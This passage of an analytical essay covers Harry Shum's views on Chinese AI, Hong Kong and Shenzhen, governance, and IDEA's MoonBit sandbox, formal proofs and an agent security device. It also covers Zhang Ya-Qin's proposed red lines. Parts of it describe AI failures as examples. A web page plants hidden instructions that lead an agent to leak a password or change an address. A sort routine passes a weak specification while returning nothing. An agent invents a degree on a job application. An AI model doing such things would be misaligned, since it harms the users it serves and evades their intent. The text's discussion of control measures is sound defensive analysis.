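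Later that month Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept its weights private. Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while releasing smaller ones, so the launch continued an old policy, even though it looks like the second-best company closing its model to compete for first place. OpenAI similarly released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025 and kept its best models closed. Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was about six months behind the frontier and fits the rule easily.

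The rule therefore fits individual models better than whole companies. A company tends to keep a model closed if it can sell it at a high price, and to open the ones that are worth more as advertising or as a standard. The chip shortage may give Chinese companies another reason to open their models, because whoever downloads an open model supplies the chips to run it. Shum is not on record as mentioning this reason.

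Gaining ground this way can be expensive. The Standard's *What the Chinese AI market showcases to the world* describes a price war that began when DeepSeek cut the price of access to its V4 model. Shares in its rivals Zhipu and MiniMax slumped, and MiniMax fell to half its peak value.

### The folded world

By November 2026 Shum was describing a different kind of gap, the one in Karpathy's "folded world". A billion people have used a large model. Of these, 20 million (2%) have used one in fields such as mathematics and programming, and about 5,000 (one in 200,000) have access to the most advanced models. Shum warned his audience that they might not be among those 5,000.

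智东西 doesn't report him applying this to China, but his audience could easily have done so. *Clash of Great Powers in the Field of Generative AI* (Tse and Ho, 2025) notes that OpenAI restricts access from China and that people in Hong Kong have needed virtual private networks to use ChatGPT. The 5,000 are probably mostly the staff and chosen partners of a few American companies, in which case very few of them work in China. The three-month gap would also be an underestimate, since Raschka compared models the public can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released.

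Still, the folds don't follow national borders very closely. Almost all Americans are outside the 5,000 too. At Shum's conference, one team reported results from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and another from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so some Chinese developers evidently use the best public models despite the restrictions. Open Chinese models also make it easier to join the 20 million, but do little to help anyone join the 5,000.

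### Hong Kong as a bridge, Shenzhen as a workshop

Shum's case for Hong Kong rests on its connections. HKU Business School, which hosted the June 2025 summit, reported that he urged universities there to use the city's position to work with industry in the Greater Bay Area, which joins Hong Kong and Macau to Shenzhen, Guangzhou and other cities in Guangdong. Xinhua reported that on 2 December 2026 he praised the city's legal system, international outlook and role as a bridge between the mainland and the world, and called it an ideal platform for building agreement on AI governance. His positions in Hong Kong also give him good reason to promote the city.

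Hong Kong is a weaker bridge for the technology itself. Washington has treated it like the mainland in its export controls since 2020, and Shum said in 2025 that companies in both places struggled to get enough computing power. A new data centre site should provide 180,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) by 2032, 36 times the current capacity, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong pushes ahead with AI development* (2026). Current capacity is therefore 5,000 petaflops, roughly the peak output of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is half the number in Shum's joke about large-model companies. Growing 36-fold in six years works out to about 1.8-fold a year, well below the fourfold growth he gave for demand.

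He makes a more specific claim about Shenzhen, that it could be the first place with a mature supply chain for robots. In October 2026, according to China Science Daily, he said that more than half the world's suppliers of humanoid robots are in China and that the Greater Bay Area benefits from having so many companies close together. With suppliers nearby, a robot maker can get a new motor or joint, test it and ask for changes within days. Guo Yandong, who founded the Shenzhen robot maker AI² Robotics (智平方), told Shenzhen Special Zone Daily (2026) that many core robot parts can draw on the existing supply chains for smartphones and electric cars.

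The evidence for China as a whole is strong. Yicai's interview with the roboticist Wang Tianmiao (2026) cites a market report that Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, or 84.7% of the world total. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the materials for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 would cost about $131,000 without Chinese suppliers and $46,000 with them. The actuators that move the joints account for $36,000 of the difference.

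These figures are less informative about Shenzhen. Unitree, one of the best-known Chinese makers of humanoids, is in Hangzhou, AgiBot is in Shanghai, and several important parts suppliers are nearby, so the Yangtze delta has a similar claim. The industry is also still some way from "mature" anywhere. The market report implies worldwide sales of about 17,000 humanoids in 2025, too few for most suppliers to settle on standard parts or build large dedicated factories. Shenzhen's best advantage is probably that its phone, drone and car industries can keep those suppliers in business until robot orders grow.

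## What has he said about risk, governance and alignment?

Shum has said much less about the risks of AI than about its uses. He has said publicly that he wants new rules for AI, but not what they should be, and his main statements on the subject end in questions.

In his September 2024 Shanghai talk, Shum said "we need new governance frameworks and systems" to suit conditions in different countries and regions. He then asked what technical means and foresight people had for building a new system from a global perspective. Huanqiu (环球网) quotes both remarks, but its statement that he called for "responsible AI" is the reporter's paraphrase.

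Shum's remark implies that existing rules are not enough and that one country's rules won't suit every other, but it doesn't specify who should regulate, which systems the rules should cover or what test a system should have to pass. Adapting rules to local conditions can also conflict with taking a global view. If a company in Hangzhou publishes a model, a firm in Jakarta adapts it to give medical advice, and a patient in Hong Kong falls ill after following that advice, each government can regulate the medical service on its own territory, but only an agreement between them would settle who should have tested the original model. A common minimum standard for models, with local rules for their uses, would satisfy both halves of Shum's remark, though he did not propose one. In December 2026, he called Hong Kong an ideal platform for building agreement on AI governance, again naming a place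 to negotiate without saying what should be agreed.

He had been more concrete at Microsoft. In 2018 he and Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote the foreword to its book *The Future Computed*, which set out six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They also set up an internal committee on AI ethics, and in 2019 Shum said Microsoft would soon add an ethics review to the checks every AI product had to pass before release. He may well still have something like this in mind when he talks about responsible AI, but he hasn't said so in his recent remarks.

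In November 2024 he asked whether the economic growth that AI brings could become the greatest human well-being, and said that researchers and industry must think about it. The question implies that growth may not improve well-being. If AI doubles a firm's output and the firm dismisses half its staff, total income may rise while many workers are worse off. Shum did not say how he would weigh the gains against the losses, or whether governments should redistribute the gains. His preference for AI that extends people's abilities suggests he would favour keeping the staff, but it is not a policy. He also asked the people who build AI to consider the question, and they have the most to gain from a favourable answer.

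智东西 covered almost three hours of his talk in November 2026 and reports no remarks by him on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), loss of control, extinction risk or a pause in development. The accounts by Huanqiu and 网易 don't report any either, and none of the three mentions his signing a joint statement on such risks or attending the international dialogues on AI safety. This is poor evidence of what he thinks, because the conference was largely a showcase for IDEA's work and a reporter with three hours of material has to leave most of it out. He may also have discussed these topics elsewhere.

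### What MoonBit can check

His institute has been working on narrower technical measures. MoonBit and the security device for agents both limit the damage an agent can do, although neither 智东西 nor 网易 reports Shum presenting them as an answer to his question about governance.

An agent that writes and runs its own code may produce a program that opens a private file or contacts an unknown server. MoonBit guards against this with a sandbox, a closed environment where a program can use only what the host machine allows. The sandbox relies on WebAssembly (Wasm), a portable format for compiled programs. It starts in microseconds, according to 网易, so an agent can use a new one for each small task.

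*AI 时代的编程语言，这次是来自中国的底层创新*, a promotional article issued through the technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced) in July 2026, gives the example of a small MoonBit program that collects the day's popular stories from the forum Hacker News and has a DeepSeek model summarise them in Chinese. A policy file lists the two internet addresses the program may contact and the access key it needs. If someone removes DeepSeek's address from the file, the system refuses the program's request to DeepSeek.

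With such a file in place, a program that secretly tried to send the user's documents to a third address would fail, but it could still send them to one of the two permitted addresses. According to the article, the policy is no proof that an authorised service won't pass on the key, and the sandbox provides much weaker isolation than an operating system can. The policy option was also still marked experimental that July. Its main benefit is probably that people can read the list before they run the program. They will need to read it because the number of MoonBit libraries grew from about 2,500 to 36,000 during 2026, and most are too new to have earned much trust.

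The sandbox does nothing about code that stays within its permissions and gives the wrong answer. Catching that is the job of MoonBit's proofs, a technique known as formal verification. The usual notation is a Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

If condition P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards.

The Synced article uses the example of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle and discarding the half that can't contain it. Here P is that the list is sorted, and Q is that the program returns the item's position or correctly reports that the item is absent. The developer also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true at every step. In this case, the invariant is that if the item is in the list, it lies between the current lower and upper limits. This is true at the start because the limits enclose the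 whole list. Each step preserves it because everything in the discarded half of a sorted list is too small or too large. If the limits close without the program finding the item, the item is not in the list.

Programmers often get this short routine wrong. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, one of Java's main developers, reported that the version in Java's standard library had contained a bug for almost a decade. The program found the middle by adding the two limits and halving the sum. Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647, so with limits of 1.2 billion and 1.5 billion, the sum of 2.7 billion wraps round to about −1.59 billion. The program then tries to read an item at a negative position and crashes. Ordinary tests missed the bug because few people test a list with more than a billion entries. A proof has to cover lists of every permitted size, but it catches this bug only if the verifier models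 the computer's limited integers instead of treating them as unlimited.

The arrangement suits AI-written code because the checking tool rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. An error in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, could still break correct code. The developers therefore verify the final assembly code, which is very close to what the processor executes.

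The weak point is the list of conditions. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition, and a tool will correctly certify it. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot in a sorting program, but omissions are much harder to spot in software that handles medical bills or traffic. Even if the model drafts the conditions as well as the code, a person still has to read them and check that none are missing.

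Developers also choose which code to prove. The MoonBit team has written 880,000 lines of code for tools that let agents work with Office documents, but neither 智东西 nor 网易 reports how much of it the team has proved. A developer would sensibly start with the code where an error would do the most harm, such as code that deletes files or moves money.

### Keeping secrets from the cloud

The security device addresses a different problem, which is that an agent needs private information to be useful. An agent applying for jobs may send a phone number, an identity number and a complete work history through several outside services. 智东西 calls the device "Secure Harness Body" once and "Secure Harness Portal" twice, while 网易 doesn't name it. "Portal" is probably right, since it appears in the detailed description.

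A small model on the device filters the user's documents before a large model in the cloud plans what to do. If the next step is to log in to a website, the local hardware operates the browser and enters the password, so the cloud model never receives it.

This could prevent several common failures. A breach at the cloud company would expose less, because the company never had the password or the removed details. A malicious web page might contain hidden instructions for the agent to reveal the user's password, but the cloud model can't reveal a password it never received. If the instructions were instead to log in and change the delivery address, protecting the password wouldn't help, because the agent can use it without seeing it. The device would have to detect that the user hadn't asked for the change.

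Filtering is similarly difficult because a medical model may need a patient's age, pregnancy and rare diagnosis to give useful advice, and those facts together may identify the patient even after the device removes the name. Removing more of them would protect the patient better but make the advice worse. A small model running on inexpensive hardware decides what to remove, and 智东西 doesn't report how often it makes mistakes.

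The prototype builds on the "security processing unit" that Shum proposed four years earlier to protect data during computation, and extends that protection to the agent's harness. Wang Jiaping, who leads the institute's security work, argues that people's trust in an agent determines how much data and authority they give it, and so how much it can do. He is probably right, but this means better protection may not lower the total risk. Someone who would never give an ordinary agent access to their bank account may give a protected agent access, and then an error does more damage.

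### A secure agent with the wrong aim

Neither product shows that a model's aims are right. Suppose a user tells an agent to get as many job interviews as possible, and it invents a degree for the CV. The program that edits the document may have a valid proof, and the sandbox may allow it to contact only the recruitment site. The device may keep the password safe and remove the identity number before anything goes to the cloud. The user would still send out a false application, even though all these protections worked.

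Developers could add a condition that every qualification in the new CV must appear in the old one. That would catch the invented degree but not an exaggerated account of a real job, and no formula can specify what an honest applicant would leave out. Alignment is largely about handling cases nobody thought to list. If a model inferred that the user wanted an honest application, it wouldn't need a separate rule for each kind of lie.

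Still, the two products have an advantage over alignment training because they don't depend on the model having good intentions. A blocked address stays blocked whether the model tries to contact it by mistake or on purpose. Safety researchers call this approach control, and it is useful because nobody can yet reliably check a model's aims. Control gets harder as agents do more, since an agent that runs a company's accounts needs permission to do things that would be harmful if done for the wrong reason.

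### Zhang Ya-Qin's red lines

Shum has been vague on these subjects, but Zhang Ya-Qin, from whom he took over Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in 2004, made five specific proposals in a signed paper of 6 June 2024, *人工智能发展的一些观点*. Zhang wants to grade models by risk and evaluate the most advanced ones, with strict standards for uses such as medicine and driving. He wants every robot or software agent to be traceable to a legally responsible person or company. He says companies, national foundations and research bodies should devote at least 10% of what they invest in large models to studying the risks. He also says no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or improperly seek power. Finally, he calls for international coordination, including common technical standards.

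An unsigned document from 清华大学智能产业研究院, Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, goes further. Its author recalls holding the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023 with the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Zhang was the fourth convener, so the document is almost certainly his. It compares the existential risk from AI to that from nuclear weapons and pandemics, and rejects the idea that engineers should finish the technology before governments regulate it. It proposes compulsory registration for systems above certain capability thresholds, including open copies and models derived from them. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The author also signed a joint statement on red lines in Beijing in March 2024.

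Zhang therefore answers many of the questions Shum leaves open. He would have governments regulate, apply the strictest rules to the most capable models, and forbid certain kinds of behaviour. His test is incomplete, because he gives no figure for the thresholds and doesn't explain when a gain in power becomes improper. The 10% rule would also need a definition of risk research, or companies could meet it by relabelling ordinary product testing.

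The red line on self-improvement is the hardest to apply. Zhang's own paper lists agents that repeatedly upgrade themselves among the main directions for AI, so applying the line depends on what counts as human approval. An engineer who reads and tests each change clearly gives approval, but one who signs off on a month of automatic changes in advance may not, even though the paperwork could look the same.

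IDEA's tools could help enforce a few of these rules. A list of permitted addresses would stop generated code from copying a model to an unknown server, as long as the code runs inside the sandbox. A device that holds the user's accounts could also record whose authority an agent acted on. The tools could do little to shut down every copy of an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because people around the world have downloaded it and run it on their own machines. For open models, the registration and testing that Zhang wants would have to come before release, while the developer still controls all the copies.
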